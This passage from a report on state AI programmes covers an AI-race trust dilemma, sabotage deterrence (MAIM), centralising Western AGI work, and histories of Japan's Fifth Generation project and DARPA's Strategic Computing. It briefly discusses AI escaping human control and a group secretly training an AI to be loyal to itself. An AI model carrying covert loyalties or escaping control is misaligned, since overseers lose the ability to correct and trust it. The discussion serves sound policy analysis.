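Some people accept all this and still think a race is inevitable, because each side will race whatever the other does. Game theorists call that a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

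| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

Suppose the United States puts the probability that China will hold back at p. Holding back is worth 10p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore say that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

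But the result depends heavily on the assumed payoffs, so the whole dispute is over whether winning such a race would be nearly as bad as losing it. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent sure that China would not race. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman's own example of a government's reasoning is less favourable to restraint. In it, American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. They think a Chinese system would be as disastrous as losing control of their own, whether or not China could control it, so they go ahead. They would hold back only if they were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one. Adding the risks of war and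 tyranny at home would lower that threshold, to 60 percent if those risks came to another 30 percentage points. Nobody has good estimates of any of these probabilities.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where they use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

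Any agreement would need a way to check for cheating. Arms control is hard when inspectors cannot tell military equipment from civilian equipment, or when looking closely enough to tell would expose other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would avoid both problems because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train models across many small sites or with much less computing. They say less about the difficulty of telling what a data centre is being used for. Companies already use the largest ones to build models for ordinary customers, so an inspector might find the building easily and still not know what its owners were trying to make.

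The danger of war is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues agree that a race would be dangerous, but they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Rendall and colleagues also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures that protect nuclear forces. If Fearon is right, there is much less reason to launch a preventive attack or to race. Rendall and colleagues still think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

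### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the same fear of attack could deter states from seeking AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance. They call the resulting balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

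According to this argument, a state with the only superintelligence could overpower even its nuclear-armed rivals. The rivals cannot rely on its promises, so they would rather risk a conflict than let it finish building one. They could also interfere, because the data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is poor and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Each government knows that its rivals would want to disrupt its own project and could do so, which gives it a reason to hold back or negotiate.

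If this is right, a Manhattan Project for AI would be a poor way to gain security. Rivals would see it as a bid for dominance, and putting the project on one site would make it easier to destroy, as Katzke and Futerman also warn.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, gives the most detailed reply. They argue that nuclear deterrence works because a missile launch is unmistakable, the victim can see who fired, and retaliation is almost certain to succeed. AI progresses in small steps, so a government would struggle to say which one justified an attack. The owner of a wrecked data centre could rebuild it or move the work elsewhere. The attacker would also have to fear retaliation, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance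 to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that critics have taken the nuclear parallel too literally. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is about prevention, like American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, so it does not require a state to survive a first strike or know who carried it out. They also propose that states should not hand AI research over entirely to a large fleet of AI systems. They argue that this limit need not be exact, since the United States has never specified how bad an attack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold.

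This answer covers several of the differences from nuclear deterrence, but not the attacker's fear of retaliation, which also matters for prevention. The answer also depends on timing. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks it might take only days or weeks. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the underlying assumption that outsiders can detect some level of progress and stop it there in time.

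Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that a government that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that continued would at least have to spend heavily on protection, and would reveal its intentions by doing so. This is a more modest claim, since it implies delay more than prevention. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also expect deterrence to slow AI development but not to stop it permanently. They warn that if laboratories became safe from cyberattack, only missiles would be left as a threat.

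A government deciding whether to start a central programme needs to know only whether rivals would probably try to interfere, not whether MAIM would be stable. Aschenbrenner wants the state involved partly to guard and harden the laboratories, but better protection may make a project look more threatening to rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against any hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

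### One Western project or several

If the United States and its allies build AGI, they need not do it in a single project. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how one project and several would affect racing, concentration of power and security. It concludes that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but tentatively judges that it would probably do more harm than good.

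The note questions Aschenbrenner's safety argument for a merger. Pooling all Western chips might indeed lengthen the lead over China, but China could respond by pooling its own resources, perhaps more efficiently. A single American project might also suffer from bureaucracy and have fewer new ideas. It might be harder to pause, too. If politicians had set it up to beat China, they would struggle to explain why it had stopped.

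Competition between companies also has some benefits, since they look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. Regulation could limit the harms, though Forethought accepts that this may be too optimistic because a new kind of risk is hard to regulate well.

Its main argument is that a single project would concentrate power and make a coup easier. The project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, which would leave everyone else relatively weaker. It would probably work more closely with the president, too. A small group inside the project could secretly train an AI system to be loyal to that group, and fewer outside experts would be in a position to notice.

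The government could write rules against these abuses, such as one letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But a monopoly follows such rules only as long as someone enforces them, whereas companies in a competitive market must offer good products to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it had become very powerful. The technical board that others have proposed, with legal power to block new models, would face the same problem.

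The arguments are more evenly balanced on security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government help, but it would also attract more determined attacks, and it might grow so large that it had more buildings and staff to protect than several smaller projects. If five laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their model weights, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. A single project could be four times as likely to lose its weights as any one of the five without leaving the country worse off. The security case for merging laboratories with equally advanced models is therefore fairly strong, unless the government can secure them all. Forethought thinks it could, but says its researchers are not experts on the subject.

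The verdict also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from this below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought it was 50 percent might accept a much greater concentration of power for even a small improvement in safety.

There are options between full centralisation and open competition. A central project could handle only safety testing and the first, most expensive stage of training, then give companies access to models nearly as good as its best. Or companies could keep competing but need a central body's permission before training a much more capable system. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either approach matters more than the number of projects.

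### Paying for people, equipment and basic research

The other argument against a central programme draws on the history of American computing, where public money often worked by supporting things that companies would not pay for. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999), a chapter of the study *Funding a Revolution*, gives the main evidence.

From 1973, US federal agencies provided about 70 percent of the funding for university research in computer science. Between 1981 and 1995 they paid for 59 to 76 percent of the field's research equipment each year. The number of university departments in computer science and engineering rose from 6 in 1965 to 148 in 1995, and the number of new computer science PhDs rose from 19 in 1966 to more than 900 in 1995. Many research managers in industry told the Council that trained students were the most valuable result of university research.

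Companies tend to avoid research when the results are far off or when competitors could use them for free. IBM and AT&T set up small AI programmes in the 1950s, but turned to more practical subjects when they saw that basic research might not pay off for more than a decade. DARPA kept funding the basic research. Its funding and industry's own efforts led to expert systems (programs that reason from hand-written rules) in the 1970s and 1980s, and to speech recognition for personal computers in the 1990s. Researchers at Berkeley gave away the source code of their database system, Ingres, and some of them later started companies or took the ideas to existing ones.

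The Council also credits the variety of federal agencies, which together covered many technical approaches. A single programme with one plan lacks that protection if the plan is wrong.

This evidence is stronger on whether public money mattered than on how best to spend it. One of the Council's main examples is SAGE, the Air Force's computer system for detecting Soviet bombers, which pioneered core memory and real-time computing. SAGE was a large military project with a single purpose, so central programmes can produce important spillovers too. The Council used selected cases and considered the benefits difficult or impossible to quantify. A 70 percent share of funding also does not show what universities and companies would have done without that money.

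The EU's planned gigafactories are partly a modern version of shared equipment. The Commission wants this "sovereign" infrastructure to be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). A data centre can serve many research groups, including those with unfashionable ideas, so the EU does not have to decide in advance which approach will succeed. But it must still guess which chips will be worth having in 2028, and the private investors may favour paying customers over students.

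Spreading money widely has its own risks. Euronews' *Can the EU's GenAI ambitions survive contact with reality?* (2026) warns of "AI-washing", in which applicants describe ordinary projects as AI to get grants and then deliver little, as happened in earlier EU schemes. If hundreds of small grants achieve nothing, the failure is also harder to notice than that of a single megaproject.

### Facts and values

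The first factual disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. The prize of a crash programme and the danger of a preventive attack are both real only if progress comes in a sudden jump.

People also disagree about whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and no secrecy or technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. They note that American technology companies, which have an interest in the matter, do much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat. But Kuiken told the US-China commission to expect surprises. If large projects are as hard to hide as Katzke and Futerman believe, the lack of public evidence is more reassuring. However, satellites can reveal a data centre more easily than its purpose, and a government could change that purpose quickly.

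Other factual questions are whether officials can secure several laboratories as effectively as one, and whether legal checks would still constrain a very powerful project.

No evidence will settle how to compare the possible disasters, and two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about which is worse. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere, and said that Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the opposite attitude from the Cold War, "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

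They could also disagree about whom to fear most. Aschenbrenner is more afraid of China winning the AI race and of unaccountable company heads, while Forethought is more afraid of a small group seizing power in Washington. Someone who thinks an American dictatorship would be nearly as bad as a Chinese one will see little to gain from beating China.

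## Whether a state can choose the technology ten years ahead: Japan's Fifth Generation project

In the late 1970s, officials at Japan's trade ministry, MITI, tried to work out what kind of computer people would need in the 1990s. With their advisers, they decided to use logic programming to build a machine that could converse, translate and reason. Over the next eleven years their engineers reached the main speed target, but hardly anyone outside the project used what they built. Other people built most of what the planners had described, usually decades later and by other methods.

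### How the ministry chose

MITI gave the study to the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry. In 1979 the centre formed a committee under Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) lists among the members managers from Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric and other manufacturers, as well as professors, government scientists and a banker.

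Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, gave American readers an account of these years by Koichi Furukawa, later a deputy director of the project's research centre. About a hundred people took part in well over a hundred meetings. They considered supercomputers, workstations and database machines, and by the end of 1980 had settled on computers that draw inferences from stored knowledge. MITI presented the plan to foreign researchers in October 1981 and started work the following April.

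The ministry's earlier computer projects had helped Japanese firms catch up with foreign ones. This time officials wanted original research and accepted that it might fail.

MITI set up a central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), and manufacturers lent it their engineers. It opened with about 40 researchers and had about 200 by the end, including foreign visitors, according to Michard (1992). Kazuhiro Fuchi, who came from a national laboratory, directed the research.

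Moto-oka, Fuchi, Hajime Karatsu of Matsushita and Hideo Aiso of Keio University had led the planning committee and its subcommittees. Gaines reported in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984) that the same four men chaired the committees that set ICOT's policy. The people best placed to abandon the method were therefore those who had chosen it.

MITI paid for the research and had to negotiate each year's budget with the finance ministry. It spent about ¥8 billion on basic technology in the first three years and ¥22 billion on subsystems in the next four. The final stage, building a complete prototype, cost about ¥21 billion over three years, plus ¥3.6 billion for an extra year of evaluation and improvement. The total was roughly ¥54 billion. A two-year follow-on project then tried to get the software into wider use.

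### A two-line logic program

Most programs are a series of steps for the computer to carry out, whereas a logic program is a list of facts and rules. ICOT began with a logic language called Prolog. Here is a complete Prolog program:

```
parent(hana, ken).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
```

The first line states that Hana is a parent of Ken. The second is a rule that X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, with `:-` meaning "if". Suppose a user asks for Ken's ancestors by typing `ancestor(Who, ken)`.

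1. Prolog looks for a line whose conclusion matches the question. The rule does, if X stands for the unknown person and Y stands for Ken.
2. Prolog replaces the question with the rule's condition, so it now has to find a parent of Ken.
3. The first line matches this new question if the unknown person is Hana. No conditions remain, so Prolog answers "hana".

The user can also ask the reverse question, whose ancestor Hana is, without changing the program. In most other languages the programmer would have to write a second procedure. But if the user asks whether Ken is an ancestor of Hana, Prolog answers no because it cannot prove that he is. As Gaines pointed out, Prolog does not distinguish between a false statement and one it has no information about.

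Each match counts as one logical inference, so the question about Ken's ancestors takes two. ICOT measured its machines' speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. The magazine Compute! (1983) put the limit for the large computers of the day at 100,000 LIPS. MITI's target was 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, at least a thousand times that limit, on a machine with about a thousand processors.

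LIPS measure only speed. A machine running at 100 million LIPS could find Ken's ancestor 50 million times a second, but it would have no more information about his family than the two lines contain.

### The technical bet

Each step in the planners' case relied on the one before it. They expected useful intelligence to consist largely of drawing inferences from a store of knowledge. Logic could express both the knowledge and the programs that used it. Special processors could then perform the matching steps of inference in hardware, and many processors working together would provide the rest of the speed needed.

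Logic programs seemed well suited to parallel processing. If two rules might answer a question, two processors can try one each. Dividing the work is harder when an answer must meet two conditions, because both processors must use the same value for each unknown.

Fuchi knew the first steps were uncertain. In an interview that Gaines quotes, he said that people had spent more than 2,000 years looking for the basic operation of thinking and had come up with logic. He added, "The result is not necessarily sufficient; it's just the one that mankind found." He wanted more research on how people think, but ICOT was already working mainly on machines to run logic programs.

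### What ICOT built

Mitsubishi built ICOT's first computer, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), which was running by December 1983. It had a single processor and performed about 30,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS), while the plan called for 100,000 to 1 million in a personal machine. ICOT's engineers wrote its operating system in their own extended version of Prolog.

The parallel machine needed a different language from Prolog, which tries one possibility at a time and goes back when it fails. The programs inside a parallel operating system must run side by side and exchange messages. Researchers in Britain and Israel had already designed logic languages for this purpose, in which the computer tests the opening condition of each rule, commits to one that passes and discards the others. ICOT's Kazunori Ueda produced a simpler version, which became the core of KL1, the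 project's main language.

Critics thought KL1 had strayed too far from the ideal of stating facts and letting the machine do the rest. Clark (1992), who had helped to invent KL1's family of languages, defended the choice in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*. He argued that no other logic language of the time could have run an operating system efficiently on many processors, but agreed that by 1992 newer languages would have been a better starting point. Even within logic programming, then, the planners' successors had to commit to a language before better ones existed.

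Progress towards a thousand processors was slow. An observer quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1989) called a 64-processor machine "quite a step down". By 1992 there were five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

Bibel confirmed in his evaluation that the project had met the target of 100 million LIPS. Furukawa's figures are consistent with this, since they imply about 200,000 LIPS for each PIM processor, or about 102 million for 512 processors if none had to wait for another. So ICOT reached the bottom of its target range with half the planned processors. It also had a parallel operating system, PIMOS, with about 133,000 lines of KL1. This was a considerable achievement for a laboratory that had started with 40 people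 and a new kind of language.

### Why so few people used it

By then ordinary computers had also become much faster. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) noted that the standard microprocessors ICOT had hoped to surpass were still improving every year. *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* (Stevens, 1992) concluded that special hardware gave knowledge-based systems no speed advantage over general-purpose machines. Stevens worked at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, which had installed ICOT's workstations and written programs for them.

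Such an advantage can disappear while the machine is being designed. Suppose a special machine would be five times as fast as an ordinary one built from the same parts, but takes four years to design. If ordinary machines double in speed every 18 months, they will be more than six times as fast after four years, so the special machine will already be behind when it arrives. Its designers can start again with newer parts, but they have to recover the design cost from a few customers, while the makers of ordinary processors can spread theirs over millions.

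Bibel accepted that this might be happening, but he was convinced that special machines would win in the end. He was partly right about AI. The chips that now train most AI models are specialised, but they do arithmetic on large tables of numbers, not logical inference. They also had a large market in video games before AI researchers adopted them, while ICOT's machines never had a comparable market.

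MITI decided in 1992 to give the software away, but it was written for special machines that most potential users didn't have. A version for ordinary Unix computers was good enough for learning KL1 but too slow for large programs, so the follow-on project set out to write a replacement ten times as fast. Ross Overbeek, another Argonne scientist, thought the software could have no commercial importance until it ran on general-purpose machines. He also wrote that ICOT had put too little effort into making the best possible applications, as opposed to demonstrations (*A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*).

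Faster hardware also did not supply the knowledge, because someone had to write every rule by hand, usually after long conversations with an expert. The plan called for a question-answering system with 10,000 inference rules. According to Gaines, the best-known expert systems of the time were MYCIN, which diagnosed infections and had about 400 rules, and R1, which worked out computer configurations and had 2,500. Gaines thought the target modest, and it may have been for a narrow subject.

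Everyday language is much harder. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so a translator has to infer from the situation who did what. A program would need rules about offices, families, weather and everything else people talk about. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made this objection to machine translation twenty years earlier, arguing that writers rely on their readers' background knowledge and sense of what is plausible.

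The planners had listed learning among the abilities a Fifth Generation computer would need. ICOT did some research on it, but most of the project's money and talent went into making inference faster.

### The evaluations of June 1992

On 3 June 1992, ICOT held a closed meeting in Tokyo at which foreign researchers it had invited assessed the project's results. These guests were hardly neutral, as ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes them as scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project. Fuchi chaired the meeting, and each of the ten speakers had ten minutes.

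Shapiro (1992), who had designed one of the languages that led to KL1, compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project one after another and urged MITI to keep ICOT open. Shapiro then made a similar case himself, suggesting about 50 research grants totalling ¥500 million a year.

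Several evaluators were open about their stake in the project. Clark said he had a vested interest, and Bibel, who had shared Fuchi's ideas since 1979, acknowledged that readers might think him biased. Bibel called the project an outstanding success. He argued that neither the targets set in 1981 nor economic effect was a suitable measure of basic research. He admitted that the project would be a total failure if judged by its economic impact, which was "probably close to zero".

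Admissions like that are stronger evidence than the praise, because the speakers had wanted a different result. Shapiro had hoped that ten years of work would prove logic programming superior and bring commercial applications within sight. He concluded that ICOT had shown the approach to be practical but not better than the alternatives. He thought part of the trouble was that ICOT's own staff had developed the applications, rather than the people who needed them.

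Hervé Gallaire had run a comparable European laboratory for three computer companies and had never believed in the grandest promises. But he wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that he had expected to see "actual use" of some of the technology. He was disappointed that the Japanese manufacturers, who had supplied the engineers and built the machines, did not seem to be adopting it.

Stevens was the most critical. He thought it possible to build a whole computing system on logic, but did not find the result easier enough to use to make people switch. He doubted that government-backed consortia could "read the market" over long periods, and recommended keeping joint projects with industry short. He also said that a negative result in basic research is not a failure, and that Japan was the only country willing to pay for these answers.

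Tick, who had worked at ICOT, credited the project with training a generation of computer scientists, a success that fewer observers had been able to judge. Engineers from several companies worked together, used electronic mail and shared their results with researchers abroad, which Japanese corporate culture did not normally allow in the early 1980s. An unusually high proportion earned doctorates, and some became professors. Several changed employers, to the surprise of companies that expected staff to stay for life. Tick wondered whether creating such networks required a national project, and would have preferred a permanent institute of computer science. That is a fair reason not to count the training as a full return on ¥54 billion, since a cheaper institution might have produced many of the same people.

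### Whether products were ever the goal

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) defend the project against the complaint about products. They write in *Japan's technology policy* that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". They argue that the project's main purpose was to do publicly funded basic research for the international community, and that it succeeded.

The original documents support only part of this. In JIPDEC's 1981 report, the planners did want Japan to stop following richer countries and to contribute to the progress of humanity. Shapiro understood the project the same way in 1982, as an attempt to answer the charge that Japan lived off other countries' ideas.

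But the planners also expected Fifth Generation computers to be "in wide use" in the 1990s. They thought the machines would raise productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and public services, and help care for an ageing population. The project would also make the Japanese computer industry more creative, help Japan meet foreign competition and give the country "bargaining power". JIPDEC (1982) repeated these aims in its journal in March, a month before work began.

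Some of the technical targets were also commercial. For example, the translation system was to cost no more than 30 percent of what human translators charged.

Bibel blamed the foreign disappointment on exaggerated expectations, and said that people had mistaken a general vision for the project's final targets. That may be true of some newspaper stories, but foreign readers could find the ambitions in the planners' own words. An extract in the American magazine Creative Computing (1984) quoted the passage about bargaining power.

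"Never" is therefore too strong. The project began with both aims, and its leaders gave research more weight over time. By 1992, ICOT's *Aim of the Project* defined the purpose as combining knowledge processing with parallel processing through logic programming. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) similarly gives the technical goal as "Parallel Inference" technologies. Both describe the method, and the project succeeded by that measure, but the planners of 1981 had wanted the method for what people could do with it.

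### The forecasts compared with events

The plan had 27 parts, most with numerical targets. The programme ended in March 1993. The table lists five of the promised abilities, with the approximate date each became available and the method that made it possible.

| Ability | Target or aim in 1981 | When it arrived | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking dictation | 10,000 words, with errors corrected by analysing the meaning | About 1997, for continuous speech on a personal computer | Statistical models of sounds and word sequences, fitted to recordings and text |
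| Playing Go | Amateur first grade | About 2009 | Playing out thousands of partly random games from a position and choosing the move that wins most often |
| Translating | 100,000 words at 90 percent accuracy | About 2016, between Japanese and English | Neural networks trained on existing translations |
| Writing programs from a description in ordinary language | No figure | About 2021 for short programs, and by 2025 for much larger ones | Large language models trained on text and code |
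| Answering questions | 5,000 words and 10,000 inference rules | About 2022, on almost any subject | Large language models |

Some of these dates are debatable. Nobody defined "90 percent accuracy" for a translation, and Japanese companies were already selling translation programs with hand-written rules in the 1980s, though users had to correct much of the output. The question-answering target is odd because it specifies the number of rules, which is part of the method. A modern chatbot contains no such rules, so it still misses the target if read literally.

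The planners expected dictation about five years too early, Go and translation some 15 to 25 years too early, and conversation and programming about 30 years too early. They were right that people would want to talk to computers in ordinary language and that software would become the main expense. They also correctly predicted portable computers and worldwide networks in the 1990s.

The project's planners should not get too much credit for foreseeing talking computers, because it is much easier to list abilities that people would like than to know how to produce them. Talking computers were already common in fiction, and J. A. Robinson, whose work in the 1960s had helped make logic programming possible, joked to a Japanese audience that he might address them in Japanese next time with the help of a Fifth Generation computer (Robinson (1983), in *Logic Programming*).

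None of the five abilities came from logic programming. Except for the early Go programs, the successful systems learned mostly from large collections of examples, so nobody had to write the knowledge down as rules. Logic did better in mathematics, where the rules are explicit and complete. One of ICOT's programs proved a theorem that had been an open problem, which impressed Overbeek, who had expected little from that part of the work. Logic is still important in mathematics, since proof-checking programs can confirm proofs produced by language models.

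### What this means for choosing a method now

The planners, a hundred well-informed people, chose an approach that many experts favoured. Gaines described in 1984 how AI researchers had turned from neural networks and learning machines, which they thought earlier enthusiasts had oversold, to systems that stored expert knowledge. Neural networks, which the planners passed over, later produced most of the promised abilities.

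Choosing neural networks in 1981 would probably not have saved the project either. Furukawa observed that the number of circuits on a chip was quadrupling every three years. If computing power followed the same trend, it grew about a millionfold between 1982 and 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition competitions. At that rate, a network that took a week to train in 2012 would have taken about 200 years on a comparable machine in 1992. Neural networks also needed huge collections of digital text and pictures, which did not exist yet. Cheap computing and plentiful data came mostly from other industries, and ICOT could not have hurried them much.

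The evaluators disagreed about how firmly a programme should keep to its chosen technology. Gallaire thought ICOT was wise to stay with one, since working on a new idea from many sides is the best way to understand it. Stevens wanted corrections along the way, so that research stayed relevant as the world changed. ICOT did make changes, such as moving from Prolog to KL1, but always within logic programming. Gallaire's advice suits a laboratory studying what one method can do, but it is less suitable for a government that has promised its citizens translation and better public services, because the government should not care which method provides them.

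A government that built a ten-year programme around large language models today would be in a stronger position than MITI was. These models already do most of what the planners of 1981 wanted, and hundreds of millions of people use them, whereas logic programming then had only a few small successes. The bet would be riskier if the goal were something the models cannot yet do, because the programme would then depend on more computing and data closing the gap, just as ICOT depended on faster inference.

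How much a government loses by choosing the wrong technology depends partly on what it funds. Trained people can move to a new method, as ICOT's engineers did, and general-purpose computers can run new software. Chips designed for one kind of model, and software that runs only on those chips, would lose most of their value if the field adopted a different kind. A government can limit the loss by buying such equipment in stages and by having people who did not choose the method decide whether to continue. MITI had the first protection because it had to request money every year, but ICOT largely lacked the second.

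## Whether money can supply a missing idea: the US Strategic Computing programme

Fear of Japan helped DARPA persuade Congress to fund Strategic Computing. The programme tried a wider range of approaches than Japan's Fifth Generation project, which depended on one method. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on it, on top of the agency's usual computing budget. The money went to chips, parallel computers, AI software and military uses for all three. The programme produced much of the hardware, but not the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised.

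The fullest account of the programme is Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book, disputed who would control its findings, and stopped paying before the historians had finished. They never saw all the records they asked for, and they got more and better documents from the garages and attics of former staff than from the agency. The book is hardly an official history, but it relies heavily on interviews with people who ran the programme and were proud of it.

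### The pyramid

Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, had helped design the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. He pictured the new programme as a pyramid. Its base was a set of services that all researchers could share, such as networks and chip-making. The next layers were new kinds of chip and then parallel computers, which would run AI software for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning. The software would support three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

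Kahn cared most about the lower layers. He wanted to develop the technology and see what it made possible. He compared research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose members could hardly have described the American West before they went. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would never pay for such open-ended research. He wanted military targets with deadlines, and expected them to drive the research. In 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined the agency, rewrite the plan around the applications.

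The schedule therefore depended on each layer being ready in time for the one above it. An engineer designing the vehicle in 1985 had to choose between computers that did not exist yet and older ones that were too slow. According to one draft of the plan, success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which cannot be scheduled.

The chip layer received nearly 30 percent of the $49.1 million budget for 1984, mostly for production lines to make chips from gallium arsenide, a possible replacement for silicon. Cooper then transferred the gallium arsenide work to the missile defence programme, and by the end of the 1986 budget year microelectronics accounted for only 4 percent of spending. Losing this work did little harm because silicon chips kept improving.

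### Thirty thousand rules

All three applications needed expert systems. In such a program a rule "fires" when its conditions are met, and the program adds the rule's conclusion to what it already knows. DARPA's targets compared with existing systems as follows:

| | Expert systems in 1983 | DARPA's target | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system | About 2,000 | 30,000 | 15 times |
| Rules fired per second | 50–100 | 12,000 | 120–240 times |
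| Time to fire every rule once | 20–40 seconds | 2.5 seconds | |

The increase in speed was the easier part, although it looks harder. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become about 100 times as fast in ten years, so ordinary progress would have covered much of the gap. Parallel machines could plausibly have supplied the rest.

As at ICOT, people had to write the rules by hand, and faster computers did not help produce them. In the early 1970s, MYCIN, the expert system for diagnosing infections, took 20 person-years of work for 475 rules, or about 24 per person-year. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years, although better tools would have shortened the job.

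Rules also interfere with one another. Suppose one rule makes a vehicle steer left when there is an obstacle ahead and open ground on the left, and another makes it avoid steep slopes. If the open ground is steep, the rules conflict, and a programmer has to decide which takes priority or write a third rule. A system with 2,000 rules has about 2 million pairs that might conflict, and one with 30,000 has about 450 million. Most pairs never conflict, but nobody can know in advance which ones will.

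Expert systems also needed a way to connect their rules to the world. A rule about obstacles is useless until another program can find an obstacle in a camera image. Gwern Branwen's essay *ARPA and SCI* (2018) lists this among the reasons expert systems gained so little from faster machines. AI in the 1980s had too little computing power, and it also had no methods that could have used more. Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020) adds that the systems handled only tightly defined inputs and were hard to keep up to date.

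DARPA's managers knew that writing each expert system from scratch was slow, so they planned a general one that could reason but had no knowledge of any subject. A customer would add rules about aircraft or ships and start work. Researchers had already removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN and sold what was left as an empty "shell". DARPA wanted a far more capable shell that could also plan, reason from uncertain facts, weigh hypothetical situations and explain its conclusions.

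In 1984 DARPA gave the job to two small Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had led the development of expert systems, had helped found one and sat on the board of the other. Neither company had built anything close to what it was promising, but Roland and Shiman note that their proposals were the best DARPA had received.

Both companies could build many of the features separately but could not make them all work together in one program. After IntelliCorp's research leader left in October 1987, each researcher worked on one part and nobody made the parts fit. Teknowledge's shell was late, and the company could not sell it. This was partly because the shell was written in LISP, the favourite language of AI researchers, while General Motors, a major investor, wanted programs in the more common language C. Prototypes for the naval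 and pilots' systems did make some use of the shell.

By then DARPA's computing office had a new head, Jack Schwartz of New York University, who had already published his doubts about expert systems. He thought they succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks and had revealed no general principles of intelligence. If so, a general expert system was impossible for the time being, however well the contractors worked. Schwartz summoned the leader of each project to a hotel dining hall, made him stand at the far end, and gave him 15 minutes to justify his funding. He let the two contracts continue with less money but made it clear that DARPA would not renew them.

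Later events support his judgement. In 1993 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's work, still believed that expert systems had a secure place in industry. But he concluded, despite having every reason to wish otherwise, that the existing technology had "no hope" of producing robust, general intelligence like that of people.

One objection is that DARPA never really tried to buy the missing idea, because it spent heavily on hardware and little on the hard part. The sums that Roland and Shiman give for the two companies add up to about $11 million, roughly 1 percent of the programme. One of those sums is what a manager requested, and it may not have been paid in full. AI as a whole received 13 percent of the first year's money.

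More money would probably not have helped much. DARPA's yearly spending on AI had tripled, from $14 million to $44 million, and one observer thought the field risked having more money than scientists. Private investors were also spending heavily on expert systems, and companies were hiring students out of graduate school to build them. None of these companies found a general method either.

### The vehicle

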